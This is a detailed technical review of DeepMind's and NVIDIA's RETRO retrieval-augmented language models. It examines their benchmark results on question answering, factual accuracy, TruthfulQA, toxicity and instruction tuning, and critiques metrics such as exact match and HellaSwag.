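|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 31.3 → 36.2 | 59.3 → 61.8 | −0.2 | 46.7 → 47.4 |
| 357 million | 43.2 → 46.2 | 57.4 → 57.2 | +0.1 | 50.0 → 50.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 56.7 → 59.0 | 62.2 → 62.7 | +0.5 | 54.3 → 55.0 |
| 8.3 billion | 72.3 → 70.6 | 67.3 → 70.7 | +0.4 | 60.0 → 60.5 |

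RETRO's average score is higher than GPT's at every model size, but only by 0.4 to 0.7 points. The same RETRO models had 15% to 27% lower perplexity than their GPT counterparts, so very little of the improvement in prediction carried over to these tasks. Wang and colleagues warn that scores vary with prompt wording, and a change in wording could plausibly move an average by half a point.

At the largest size, RETRO did worse than GPT on five tasks, better on three and the same on one. Its average was higher only because it gained 5.7 points on HANS, which tests whether a model judges logical inferences properly or relies on misleading shortcuts such as shared words. Without HANS, its average would be 0.1 points lower than GPT's. HANS requires no particular factual knowledge, and it isn't clear why a database would help with it.

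DeepMind's RETRO models beat their baselines by 4 to 10 points on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word. NVIDIA's ranged from 0.9 points better than their baselines to 1.2 points worse. LAMBADA's passages come from novels, and DeepMind's much larger database may have contained more text from those novels, though neither company checked.

### Does HellaSwag measure factual knowledge?

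HellaSwag accounts for most of RETRO's advantage at the two smallest sizes. Wang and colleagues count it as knowledge-intensive because, they argue, factual knowledge helps with the reasoning, but Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built it to test common sense. Each question gives the start of a video caption or a how-to article from WikiHow, and the model chooses the right continuation from four. In one example, a woman chases a dog that she wants to bathe, and the right ending is that she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. People choose correctly 95.6% of the time, without needing to know names or dates.

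The benchmark does not measure common sense very well either. The wrong endings come from an early language model, and many are easy to spot. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, had a newer model check all 10,042 validation questions, and it found absurd wrong endings in 85% of them. One offers a choice of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl" seats. They then tested ten models without the questions, or with Latin filler text in their place, and about 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. With only the four endings to go on, the models picked the right one 32% to 65% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

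A high HellaSwag score depends largely on recognising which of four texts looks like human writing. RETRO's gain on the test probably reflects the improvement in next-word prediction that DeepMind and NVIDIA had already measured. Like the improvement in perplexity, it is largest for small models. Leakage may also add to the gain. About two thirds of the validation questions come from WikiHow, and their correct endings are the actual text of the articles, so a web database that includes those articles could contain the answers word for word.

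RETRO's advantage also disappears as the models get larger. After NVIDIA fine-tuned the models on HellaSwag, RETRO led by 5.4 points at the smallest size, 2.4 at the next and 0.8 at 1.3 billion parameters, but trailed by 0.8 at the largest.

BoolQ is closer to a factual test because it consists of yes-or-no questions about the world, but its standard form supplies a passage containing the answer to each question, so it tests reading more than recall. RETRO gained on BoolQ at three of the four model sizes, by 3.4 points at the largest, but the gains did not follow any pattern with size.

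### GPT with RETRO's neighbours in its prompt

To find out whether a model needs to learn to use retrieved text, Wang and colleagues gave the ordinary GPT models the top retrieved neighbour from RETRO's database on HellaSwag, as plain text before the question. Accuracy collapsed:

| GPT model | Without the neighbour | With the neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 126 million parameters | 31.3% | 24.5% |
| 357 million | 43.2% | 25.2% |
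| 1.3 billion | 56.7% | 24.2% |
| 8.3 billion | 72.3% | 24.1% |

All four scores with the neighbour are at chance level. Wang and colleagues suggest that the neighbours are noisy and that GPT relies on them too heavily because it was not trained to use them. They take this as evidence for pretraining with retrieval, because RETRO receives text from the same search without a similar loss of accuracy.

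Noise alone probably can't explain this result. Chizhov and colleagues found that models did far better than chance with the question missing or replaced by meaningless text, because the endings alone contain many clues to the right answer. A model that has the question plus an irrelevant passage should do at least as well as one with no question. It is also odd that models with abilities ranging from 31% to 72% all fell to the same level. That pattern would fit a fault in the test, for instance in how the software joined the neighbour to the question or compared the endings.

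Other results show that ordinary models can use retrieved text in the prompt. Shao and colleagues lowered Llama-2's perplexity by placing three passages in its prompt, with no special training. NVIDIA's GPT answered about a quarter of Natural Questions correctly when given a DPR passage, without fine-tuning. The sharp drop on HellaSwag is therefore weak evidence that ordinary models need pretraining with retrieval.

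### What exact match can and cannot show

The Natural Questions and TriviaQA results all rest on exact match, which often rejects correct answers. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, checked this by hand. They collected the answers of 12 systems to 301 of the Natural Questions, and two people judged each answer with the help of a search engine, while a third settled disagreements. These are four of the systems:

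| System | Exact match | Correct according to people |
|---|---|---|
| DPR | 45.9% | 58.8% |
| FiD | 47.8% | 64.8% |
| InstructGPT, closed-book, 64 example questions in the prompt | 33.9% | 75.8% |
| InstructGPT, closed-book, no examples | 12.6% | 71.4% |

InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that had no retrieved text in this test, ranked last by exact match but first by human judgment when its prompt included examples. About half of the answers that exact match wrongly rejected meant the same as the reference but used different words. Others were more or less specific than the reference, such as "1960" when the reference was "July 4, 1960". Some of the benchmark's reference answers are also wrong.

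Exact-match scoring matters most for NVIDIA's zero-shot results, because a model that has not learned the benchmark's style tends to answer in sentences, which exact match rejects. The actual rate of correct answers could be much higher than the scores of 24.4% and 25.9%, and the small gap between them could come from differences in answer length.

The scores after fine-tuning are more reliable because all the models have learned to give short answers in the same style. Kamalloo and colleagues found that human judgment raised the exact-match scores of ten retrieval systems with such training by 12.9 to 22.3 points. The exact-match scores of two such systems can therefore differ by up to about 9 points for reasons unrelated to correctness. The 13.2-point gain from RETRO to RETRO++ on Natural Questions is larger than that, and the two are nearly the same model. The 3.2-point lead of RETRO++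 over GPT with retrieval is within the 9-point range.

Exact match accepts wrong answers much less often than it rejects correct ones. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) reports human judgments of 1,200 answers from four models. Exact match accepted only 22% of the answers that people had judged correct, but only one of the 239 that they had judged wrong. A rise in exact match therefore usually means that a model is giving more correct answers, though the score understates their number.

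Exact match does not measure hallucination. The 54.5% of DeepMind's RETRO answers that did not match include correct answers worded differently as well as false ones, and a refusal scores the same as an invented name. A model can therefore improve its score while making just as many false statements, if it replaces refusals or differently worded correct answers with matching ones.

Exact match also does not compare answers with the retrieved passages, so it cannot measure grounding. In another example from NVIDIA, the question is where the hotel in the film *The Shining* is, and the reference answer is the Stanley Hotel. RETRO++ answered "stanley hotel", which was marked correct, and GPT answered "estes park colorado", which was not. GPT's answer gives the Stanley's location, so it arguably fits the question better. But the retrieved passages support neither answer, and they contradict the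 one marked correct. Two of them state that the filmmakers used Timberline Lodge in Oregon for exterior shots of the hotel, and another mentions the Stanley as the hotel in a 1997 television version.

To study grounding, researchers must separately judge each answer against its source. In the 2023 study of 1,200 answers, the researchers also gave the models passages known to contain the answer and asked people whether the responses stuck to them. The passages fully supported 85.3% of 544 responses, partially supported 9% and did not support 5.7%. The models that gave the most correct answers scored lower on an automatic measure of faithfulness to the passages than Flan-T5, a Google model that gave shorter answers. Neither DeepMind nor NVIDIA reported such judgments for RETRO's answers.

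Some more lenient evaluations accept any response that contains the reference answer. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) points out that this rule would accept a response saying that both Ernest Hemingway and F. Scott Fitzgerald wrote *The Great Gatsby*. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) puts correct answers that include a false or unsupported addition in their own category and ranks them below answers that are merely incomplete. Exact match rejects such answers, but it only works for questions with short, fixed answers. The answers in Natural Questions average about two words, which leaves little room for additional false claims. A paragraph of free text can contain many, and there is no reference answer to compare it with.

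## Text-generation tests: factual errors, falsehoods and toxicity

Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind had RETRO write longer passages and concluded from them that "retrieval reduces hallucinations" and makes the model more knowledgeable. Their evidence is a handful of samples and a citation of *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021), a Facebook AI paper about chatbots. They did not count errors, but NVIDIA measured them in RETRO's output two years later and found a small improvement with one method of generating text and almost none with another.

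### DeepMind's samples

The DeepMind paper prints four prompts, each with two continuations from the 7.5-billion-parameter model, one from RETRO[ON] and one from RETRO[OFF]. One prompt, which the researchers say they chose themselves, is "Beavers are interesting animals that live near rivers. They build". RETRO[OFF] continued with "dams to create ponds" and then moved on to frogs, golden retrievers, kangaroos, meerkats, mice, penguins and rabbits. RETRO[ON] kept to beavers. Borgeaud and colleagues credit the retrieved passages, probably rightly, since all the passages were about beavers.

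But the RETRO[ON] sample, which stays on topic, is less accurate. Most of what RETRO[OFF] wrote about the other animals is true. RETRO[ON] wrote that beavers build "their houses called beaver dams", which is false, because beavers live in lodges and build dams to make ponds. Both passages retrieved at that point use "lodges" correctly. It later wrote that beavers gnaw at rocks. According to the passages, beavers pick up rocks for their dams and gnaw at trees, so the model seems to have merged the two. RETRO[ON] would have avoided both errors by following its sources more closely.

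The other three prompts are the opening of *Hamlet*, the opening of the French Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen, and the first 100 decimals of pi. RETRO[ON] continued all three almost perfectly by copying from retrieved passages that contained the same text. RETRO[OFF] invented a scene in which Francisco keeps repeating "Approach me not". It moved the right to property from Article 17 of the Declaration to Article 3 and got the third digit of pi it generated wrong.

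These are large gains in accuracy for a reader who wants the actual text. Reproducing these texts is also the easiest case for RETRO, because many websites carry them and the copies agree. In the beaver sample, which is closer to ordinary use, the model had to compose its own sentences from several passages, and the passages did not prevent mistakes.

### Conversation with and without retrieval

Shuster and colleagues did count errors, but in a different kind of system. They fine-tuned BART-Large, a 400-million-parameter model, on Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations in which one of the two people could consult Wikipedia. One version replied using only its weights. Others first fetched Wikipedia passages with DPR, the search system DeepMind also used for its question-answering test, and combined them using the methods of RAG or FiD.

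Researchers from the laboratory then judged about 100 replies from each model, on topics that the training conversations did not cover. They noted whether a reply contained some correct information, whether any of it was false or a mixture of ideas, and whether it made them want to continue the conversation. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Passages | Some correct information | Some false information | Engaging |
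|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | none | 34.1% | 68.2% | 85.5% |
| RAG | 5 | 93.2% | 17.0% | 77.4% |
| RAG | 25 | 88.7% | 21.5% | 81.9% |
| FiD with a retriever trained by RAG | 5 | 96.1% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| FiD with a retriever trained by RAG | 25 | 81.4% | 19.8% | 81.4% |

In one conversation about the footballer Thierry Henry, the model without retrieval replied that he was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams. The RAG model correctly gave 1977 and described him as French.

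The raters worked in the same laboratory and saw the retrieved passage next to each reply, so they could presumably tell which replies came from a model with retrieval. This could have influenced their ratings, but hardly enough to explain a fall from 68% to between 8% and 22%. The paper is good evidence that retrieval can greatly reduce false statements in conversation.

The Facebook results are weaker evidence about RETRO. The Facebook models were trained on conversations in which a person's reply drew on a Wikipedia article, so they learned to state facts from a passage. They also searched only Wikipedia, using DPR, whereas RETRO searches mostly general web text. The baseline was a small model that got facts wrong in most of its replies, which left much room for improvement.

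### FactualityPrompts

Wang and colleagues tested the 1.5-billion-parameter RETRO against the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT on a benchmark that several of them had helped build. The benchmark, from *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (Lee, Ping and colleagues, 2022), has 16,000 opening sentences, some true ("One of lung cancer's symptoms is shortness of breath") and some false ("Cancer can be prevented by drinking too much alcohol"). The model continues each one, and software checks the continuation against Wikipedia in two ways.

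The first measure is the named-entity error:

error = names in the text that are absent from the reference page / all names in the text.

The reference page is the Wikipedia article that human annotators linked to the opening sentence. A partial match counts, so "Obama" matches "Barack Hussein Obama II". The second measure is the entailment ratio, the share of continuations that follow logically from the Wikipedia sentences closest to them. A separate language model judges whether they follow, and a continuation that the sentences neither support nor contradict counts as a failure.

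Both measures are approximate. A true statement fails if the reference page omits it, and a false statement can pass the name check if it uses the right names. Lee and colleagues compared the measures with human fact-checks of 200 continuations. The correlation with the judgments of one of the researchers was 0.81 for entailment and −0.77 for name errors. After a majority vote between that researcher and two paid annotators, the correlations weakened to 0.47 and −0.46. A few later pretraining experiments use a finer method that splits a text into single claims and checks each one.

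NVIDIA's results, with GPT first and RETRO second, were:

| Opening sentence | Choice of next token | Names absent from the page | Continuations entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | greedy | 39.87% → 37.42% | 12.91% → 16.66% |
| False | greedy | 45.02% → 42.45% | 8.75% → 10.88% |
| True | random | 52.42% → 52.14% | 2.93% → 3.11% |
| False | random | 56.82% → 56.75% | 2.04% → 2.06% |

Wang and colleagues describe the first measure as the share of continuations that contain a wrong name. But their GPT figures are identical to those Lee and colleagues published for a model of the same size, so they evidently used the original definition.

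With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, RETRO was better on all four comparisons. On true openings, its name errors fell by 2.45 percentage points, or 6% of GPT's errors, and its entailment ratio rose by 3.75 points, or 29%. Lee and colleagues found that an ordinary model of 8.3 billion parameters, also with greedy decoding, had a name error of 28.06% and an entailment ratio of 22.80%. Interpolating between the two sizes suggests that an ordinary model would need about 1.9 billion parameters to match RETRO on names and about 2.6 billion to match it on entailment. It would need about 6.7 billion to match the same RETRO model's perplexity on held-out text.

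Even that may make RETRO look slightly better than it is. In Lee and colleagues' results, a 357-million-parameter model had a higher entailment ratio on factual prompts (14.25%) than RETRO's 1.3-billion-parameter baseline, so a difference of a percentage point or two can come from something other than knowledge.

In random sampling, the model draws the next token by chance from the most probable candidates, which together make up 90% of the probability. Wang and colleagues write that RETRO showed a significant improvement with both methods, but with random sampling the largest of the four differences is 0.28 points. Lee and colleagues' explanation for the high error rates under sampling probably applies here too. If a wrong name has a 5% chance, the model will write it about one time in twenty, even when the correct name is by far the most likely. Retrieval therefore has to remove nearly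 all the probability from wrong names to eliminate these errors.

Changing from random to greedy decoding lowered GPT's name error by 12.55 points, five times as much as adding retrieval did afterwards. But when Lee and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model used greedy decoding on true openings, a third of its texts got stuck repeating themselves. So retrieval improved accuracy mainly with a decoding method that few people would use to write long texts with a model of this size.

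In RETRO's best setting, more than a third of the names in its texts still did not appear on the reference page, and the page did not entail 83% of the continuations. If name errors were independent of each other, a text with two names would contain at least one unsupported name 61% of the time. Some of the unsupported statements are true but missing from the page, but a reader would still need to check such a text before relying on it.

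The test conditions also favoured RETRO. To save computing time, Wang and colleagues replaced the full database with Wikipedia, which the benchmark also uses to check answers. RETRO could in principle retrieve the page used as the reference, and any name it copied from there counted as correct. The improvement might be smaller with a database of general web pages.

NVIDIA did not report how often either model avoided making factual claims. The benchmark sets aside continuations that contain no checkable facts, such as opinions and small talk, so a model would get no credit for expressing uncertainty. NVIDIA also did not compare RETRO's statements with the passages it had retrieved. Names that RETRO repeated from a passage about something else could count as errors, while a correct name generated from its weights counted as a success even if RETRO had not used the passages. The results are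 therefore an imperfect measure of factual accuracy and do not measure grounding, meaning whether the retrieved passages supported RETRO's statements.

### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (2021) is a set of 817 questions about subjects on which many people hold false beliefs. In its main task, a model writes an answer and human judges decide whether it is true and informative. Wang and colleagues used the multiple-choice version, so the models did not write their own answers.

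It has two scores, which *No One Size Fits All* (2026) defines clearly. For MC1, each question has four or five options of which one is true, and the score is the share of questions on which the model picks it. For MC2, several options can be true, and the score is the share of the probability that the model gives to the true ones. NVIDIA ran the test with a prompt containing six example questions and answers, and again with the question alone:

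| Model and database | MC1, with examples | MC1, question alone | MC2, with examples | MC2, question alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.222 | 0.234 | 0.377 | 0.435 |
| RETRO, pretraining database | 0.239 | 0.248 | 0.382 | 0.439 |
| RETRO, Wikipedia | not reported | 0.242 | not reported | 0.437 |
| RETRO, Wikipedia searched with DPR | not reported | 0.245 | not reported | 0.439 |

RETRO scored higher every time, but only slightly. The largest gain, from 0.222 to 0.239, amounts to 14 more correct answers out of 817, which could easily be chance. Guessing would give an MC1 score between 0.20 and 0.25, so neither model did clearly better than guessing. This is common for models that have had no training after pretraining. *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning* (2024) lists MC1 scores of 0.236 for Meta's LLaMA-7B and 0.246 for Llama 2 7B, models several times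 larger than NVIDIA's.

Wang and colleagues also compare the databases and conclude that a larger collection of text or a search system trained on questions improves accuracy, because both scored higher than plain Wikipedia. The differences are 0.006 and 0.003, or five and two questions, too few to support a conclusion about databases.

The researchers suggest that retrieval helped less on TruthfulQA than on FactualityPrompts because TruthfulQA's questions are adversarial. No passage helps with "Are all dogs dogs?" or "Are you an artificial intelligence?" Another possible reason is that many people repeat popular misconceptions, so a search of the web for text similar to a question about one may return the misconception as readily as the correction.

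### Repetition and readers' ratings

Retrieval had a clearer effect on how the text reads. Wang and colleagues gave each model 5,000 prompts, sampled up to 200 tokens for each, and counted a text as repetitive if it ended with a phrase of at least two tokens occurring three times or more. The share of such texts was lower for RETRO at every size:

| Size of the GPT model | GPT | RETRO |
|---|---|---|
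| 126 million | 2.86% | 2.26% |
| 357 million | 1.70% | 1.50% |
| 1.3 billion | 1.44% | 0.96% |
| 8.3 billion | 1.40% | 1.12% |

RETRO reduces repetition by about 21% on average. The absolute reduction is small because repetition is already rare with random sampling. At the largest model size, 56 of 5,000 texts were repetitive, compared with 70 without RETRO. Wang and colleagues suggest that RETRO escapes loops by drawing on human-written text, which fits the *Hamlet* sample. Measures of diversity and vocabulary hardly changed.

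Paid raters also scored 200 continuations from each of the largest models, on a scale from 1 to 5, for relevance to the prompt and for fluency. They did not check facts. With 20 ratings per text, RETRO averaged 3.726 for relevance and GPT averaged 3.715. For fluency, the averages were 3.826 and 3.818. These differences are negligible, so inserting new passages every 64 tokens doesn't make the text noticeably less coherent.

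### Toxicity and the choice of database

The test in which the database mattered most clearly was about offensive language. Wang and colleagues took 10,000 prompts from the benchmark RealToxicityPrompts and had the 1.5-billion-parameter RETRO and its GPT counterpart write 25 short continuations of each, up to 20 tokens long. RETRO searched its database again after every two tokens. An automatic classifier, Perspective API, gave every continuation a toxicity score between 0 and 1. The table shows the average of the worst score per prompt, and the probability that at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or higher:

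| Model and database | Average worst score | Probability, all prompts | Probability, toxic prompts | Probability, nontoxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.44 | 37% | 74% | 27% |
| RETRO, pretraining database | 0.46 | 40% | 76% | 30% |
| RETRO, pretraining database, two least toxic of ten neighbours | 0.46 | 39% | 76% | 29% |
| RETRO, Wikipedia | 0.43 | 35% | 73% | 25% |

RETRO was more toxic than GPT when it retrieved from its pretraining database and less toxic when it retrieved from Wikipedia. The weights were the same in both cases, so the five-point difference between them comes entirely from the retrieved text. Passages from the pretraining database had an average toxicity of 0.177, compared with 0.146 for the text RETRO generated with them. Passages from Wikipedia averaged 0.132.

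Borgeaud and colleagues had warned that retrieval could amplify biases in the data, and suggested that developers could correct a finished model by removing harmful text from its database. NVIDIA's results partly support this suggestion. Replacing the whole database reduced toxicity, but giving the model only the least toxic of its nearest neighbours made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues think this is because neighbours further down the list are less similar to the prompt and so have little effect on the model's output.

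False statements in the database probably carry over into RETRO's writing in the same way, and Wang and colleagues list inaccurate or outdated text in the database among their method's limitations. But they did not run the equivalent experiment, since they used only Wikipedia on FactualityPrompts, and the TruthfulQA scores with different databases were too close to tell apart. These tests therefore don't show how much a less reliable database would increase RETRO's factual errors in free writing.

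### Does better prediction mean more accurate text?

Retrieval lowered the perplexity of NVIDIA's 1.3-billion-parameter model by 20% but barely changed its error rate on names when it sampled at random. One reason is that in a perplexity test, the model predicts and searches from correct, well-written human text, whereas when it generates text, both depend on its own earlier output, including any mistakes.

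A model can also get better at predicting text while making more false statements. When Shuster and colleagues increased the number of passages from 5 to 25, perplexity on unfamiliar topics improved from 13.4 to 13.0 for their RAG model and from 12.7 to 12.1 for the FiD version. But the share of replies in which raters found false information rose from 17.0% to 21.5% for RAG and from 7.9% to 19.8% for FiD. The additional passages apparently helped the models predict ordinary wording but also gave them more facts to mix up.

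*Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (Muhlgay et al., 2023) introduced FACTOR, a test designed to separate factual knowledge from skill at predicting style and common phrases. The model receives the beginning of a real document and four versions of the next sentence. One is the original, and the others contain a small error, such as 1987 in place of 1985. The model passes if it gives the original the highest average log-probability per token. Because all four sentences have nearly the same wording, skill at predicting style and common phrases helps little.

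On Wikipedia text, Meta's OPT-66B had a worse perplexity than the much smaller GPT-J-6B but a better FACTOR score. Muhlgay and colleagues had people check text written by the two models, and OPT-66B's was more accurate, in line with the FACTOR scores. The researchers also added Wikipedia passages to the prompts of ordinary models, excluding the articles used in the test, and the models' FACTOR scores improved. Retrieval can thus help a model tell a true sentence from a similar false one, even when it cannot retrieve the sentence itself. NVIDIA's 2023 evaluation of RETRO did not include FACTOR.

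*kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) tests whether lower perplexity comes with better generated text in kNN-LM, the system closest to RETRO in purpose. Adding kNN-LM's token-by-token lookup to a 117-million-parameter model reduced its perplexity on WikiText-103 from 14.8 to 12.6. The researchers then had the model continue 5,000 Wikipedia passages with and without the lookup. To check for invented names, they scored how well the names in each continuation matched those in the real article, from 0 to 1. The score was 0.14 without retrieval and 0.13 with it. Three professional editors and teachers compared 45 pairs of continuations and preferred the model without retrieval 51% of the time.

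The paper gives two reasons. First, kNN-LM made the correct next token more likely only 42% of the time. It improved the average because the gains on those tokens were large, but when the model generates text, slightly worse predictions on the other 58% offset them. Second, the predictions from retrieved tokens became less certain as the generated text grew longer, probably because the search was based on the model's own writing.

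The first reason applies less to RETRO. kNN-LM gives the retrieved tokens a fixed weight of 25% in every prediction, whether or not they are useful. RETRO learns during training how much to use its passages at each position, and with a poor database its perplexity was no worse than the baseline's. The second reason does apply, since RETRO also searches with text it has written. The kNN-LM researchers say RETRO may have similar problems but did not test it. Their editors disagreed on 28 of the 45 pairs, partly because the model was so small that both versions wrote badly, so the comparison could have missed a modest benefit.

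## Tests at 48 billion parameters, with and without the retrieval encoder

NVIDIA tested factual accuracy in free text on a RETRO model with 1.5 billion parameters, then built one with 48 billion. Using retrieval from the first training step would have taken about 31% more compute, so NVIDIA added the retrieval layers to an ordinary model it had already trained. DeepMind introduced this shortcut, called retrofitting, in the original RETRO paper.

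### Retrofitting

Borgeaud and colleagues froze the weights of trained baseline models and inserted a randomly initialized retrieval encoder and chunked cross-attention (CCA) layers. They then trained only the new parts, which make up less than 10% of the weights in the largest model. This took 6 million sequences, 3% of the number used to train the baselines. The retrofitted models soon predicted text better than the baselines and came close to RETRO models trained from scratch. With retrieval switched off, they were identical to the original models.

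DeepMind also tried training all the weights and consistently found that freezing the original ones worked best. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA found the opposite when they continued training an 823-million-parameter model with retrieval on 100 billion more tokens, once with the original weights frozen and once with all weights trainable. The unfrozen version learned faster and reached a lower perplexity.

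The two results may not conflict. DeepMind says it froze the weights partly because training all of them made the model worse at predicting text without retrieval, while NVIDIA compared the two versions with retrieval on. NVIDIA also trained on about eight times as many tokens, and its learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, was a tenth of DeepMind's for models of similar size. If DeepMind kept its higher rate when it unfroze the weights, the early steps could have damaged the decoder while the new layers were still producing noise. Neither company tested this.

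Training with retrieval doesn't change a frozen decoder, so removing the encoder and the CCA layers restores the original model. The same training can improve or worsen an unfrozen decoder, and NVIDIA's most surprising result depends on this difference.

### The 48-billion-parameter model

NVIDIA first trained an ordinary GPT model with 43 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens of English text. It then added a retrieval encoder and CCA layers, about 5 billion parameters in total, and trained the combined model on another 100 billion tokens. The encoder has two layers, like DeepMind's, but its vectors are as long as the decoder's.

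As a control, NVIDIA continued training the same 43-billion-parameter GPT on the same 100 billion tokens, with the same schedule but without retrieval. Both models trained on 1.2 trillion tokens in total. The 1.2-trillion-token retrieval database came from the same corpus, so retrieval gave RETRO no additional text, as in NVIDIA's earlier replication.

Retrieval added 2.58% to the total training compute. That figure, from Wang and colleagues, excludes computing the database's BERT vectors, which would raise it to about 3.1%. A model without retrieval would gain very little from 3% more training, so the extra compute can't explain much of the difference between the two models.

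The additional training without retrieval improved GPT's perplexity only slightly. RETRO's perplexity was much lower, matching or beating that of GPT models with four times as many parameters. This agrees with results for NVIDIA's earlier, smaller models, where RETRO matched GPT models with 2.6 to 4.5 times as many parameters. In those earlier models the gain from retrieval shrank as the models grew, but Wang and colleagues found that it did not shrink between 8 billion and 48 billion parameters. The larger database may be one reason. NVIDIA held out 1% of the corpus for this test and kept it out of the database, though near-copies of the held-out pages may have remained there.

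### A gate that closes the retrieval path

A newly pretrained model can continue text but follows requests poorly, so NVIDIA trained both models on 128,000 sample conversations, a step called instruction tuning. Wang and colleagues call the tuned RETRO model InstructRetro.

The conversations came without retrieved neighbours. NVIDIA could have searched the pretraining corpus for some, but Wang and colleagues expected the results to be noisy compared with the carefully chosen conversations. They put a gate on each CCA layer instead. For a position with vector h and retrieved text E, the layer's output becomes

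h + g × CA(h, E),

where g is 1 during pretraining and 0 during instruction tuning. When g is 0, the layer passes h on unchanged and the model works as an ordinary decoder. The encoder and the CCA layers also stop learning, because they no longer affect the output. RETRO therefore learned to follow instructions entirely without its retrieval layers.

### Results on fifteen tasks

Wang and colleagues then tested the models on fifteen tasks, with no example answers in the prompt. For Natural Questions, TriviaQA and the four tasks with long answers, the prompt included five passages that a search system called DRAGON+ found in a collection suited to the task. The other tasks come with their own texts. RETRO and the control received the same passages, which makes this a fairer comparison than NVIDIA's earlier test of RETRO++, in which GPT had only one passage.

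NVIDIA ran InstructRetro with and without its retrieval encoder. With the gate closed, the model is a 43-billion-parameter decoder with the same design as the control. Opening the gate adds the encoder, for a total of 48 billion parameters, and two of the retrieved passages also go through the encoder. F1 gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer, unlike exact match. ROUGE, used for summaries, counts words and phrases shared with a human-written summary.

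| Task | Measure | GPT control, 43B | InstructRetro without encoder, 43B | InstructRetro with encoder, 48B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | exact match | 37.0 | 38.9 | 38.6 |
| TriviaQA | exact match | 78.1 | 78.3 | 77.8 |
| NewsQA | F1 | 52.4 | 57.4 | 57.0 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | F1 | 72.4 | 77.1 | 76.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | F1 | 70.7 | 75.6 | 74.8 |
| Quoref | F1 | 71.5 | 76.2 | 76.1 |
| NarrativeQA | F1 | 53.9 | 60.0 | 59.8 |
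| DROP | F1 | 51.8 | 54.8 | 54.6 |
| doc2dial (long answers) | F1 | 32.87 | 35.74 | 35.95 |
| Car manual 1 (long answers) | F1 | 58.18 | 63.52 | 63.16 |
| Car manual 2 (long answers) | F1 | 50.88 | 57.49 | 56.82 |
| IT documentation (long answers) | F1 | 31.40 | 34.08 | 34.07 |
| GovReport (summaries) | ROUGE | 12.59 | 17.46 | not reported |
| SummScreenFD (summaries) | ROUGE | 10.43 | 10.93 | not reported |
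| QMSum (summaries) | ROUGE | 15.06 | 15.61 | not reported |

InstructRetro without the encoder beat the control on every task. Wang and colleagues report average relative gains of 7% on the eight tasks with short answers, 10% on the four with long answers and 16% on summaries. On Natural Questions, for instance, an increase from 37.0 to 38.9 counts as 5%. In absolute terms, the average gain on the eight short-answer tasks is 3.8 points.

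The 16% gain on summaries comes mostly from GovReport, a set of long government reports, where the score rose by 39%, compared with 5% and 4% on the other two sets. The control's GovReport score also looks unusually low. Llama 2 70B, an ordinary Meta model, scored higher there, at 16.98, but slightly lower than the control on the other two sets. Much of the 16% may therefore reflect this control's weakness on very long texts.

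### Which tasks bear on factual accuracy

Natural Questions and TriviaQA, the only two of the fifteen tasks made up of general questions about the world, show the smallest gains among the question-answering tasks, at 1.9 and 0.2 points. The gain on Natural Questions is close to the 1.5 points by which RETRO++ led GPT in NVIDIA's earlier test with instruction tuning, and differences in how the models word their answers could account for either gain. Before instruction tuning, the larger RETRO models had lost most of their lead on Natural Questions, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the models' difficulty following instructions. The lead returned after tuning but stayed small.

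The gains were larger, 3 to 6 points, on the six tasks that give the model a text containing the information it needs. SQuAD, NewsQA, NarrativeQA and Quoref test whether a model can find the answer in a passage, and DROP also requires steps such as counting and arithmetic. These tasks measure how well a model reads, which is part of grounding, because a model that misreads its source will make claims the source doesn't support.

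SQuAD 2.0 comes closest to a test of hallucination because some of its questions have no answer in the passage. NVIDIA's prompt told the models to indicate when a question had no answer. Exact match rose by 5.0 points on SQuAD 2.0 and by 4.6 on SQuAD 1.1, in which every question has an answer. If pretraining with retrieval had taught the model to notice missing evidence, the gain on SQuAD 2.0 should have been noticeably larger.

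The long-answer tasks resemble customer support, with questions about particular car models or IT products and answers that should follow the documentation. Accuracy matters a great deal here, but F1 measures it crudely. An otherwise correct answer that gives the wrong tyre pressure loses credit for only one word. ROUGE has the same weakness for summaries. Three of the four datasets are private, so other researchers can't check the results.

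NVIDIA did not repeat its FactualityPrompts or TruthfulQA tests on the larger model. Wang and colleagues had no one check the statements in InstructRetro's answers for truth or for support in the passages, though they write in their impact statement that it significantly improves the generation of factual and grounded text. None of the fifteen tasks used the 1.2-trillion-token database, since all the passages came from DRAGON+ or from the tasks themselves. The results therefore can't show whether a very large database makes a large model more accurate.

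### Why the encoder made no difference

InstructRetro did slightly better without its retrieval encoder, the part that defines RETRO, on all eight short-answer tasks and three of the four long-answer ones. The largest difference in F1 was 0.8 points. Without the encoder, the model is an ordinary decoder, and it still did better than the control.

The decoder beat a control of the same size and design. Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining with retrieval made the model better at using information in its context, wherever that information comes from. This is plausible because they left the decoder unfrozen, but it is not clear how the skill would transfer, because the neighbours arrived through chunked cross-attention during pretraining, while the test passages were in the ordinary input, which the decoder processes with self-attention.

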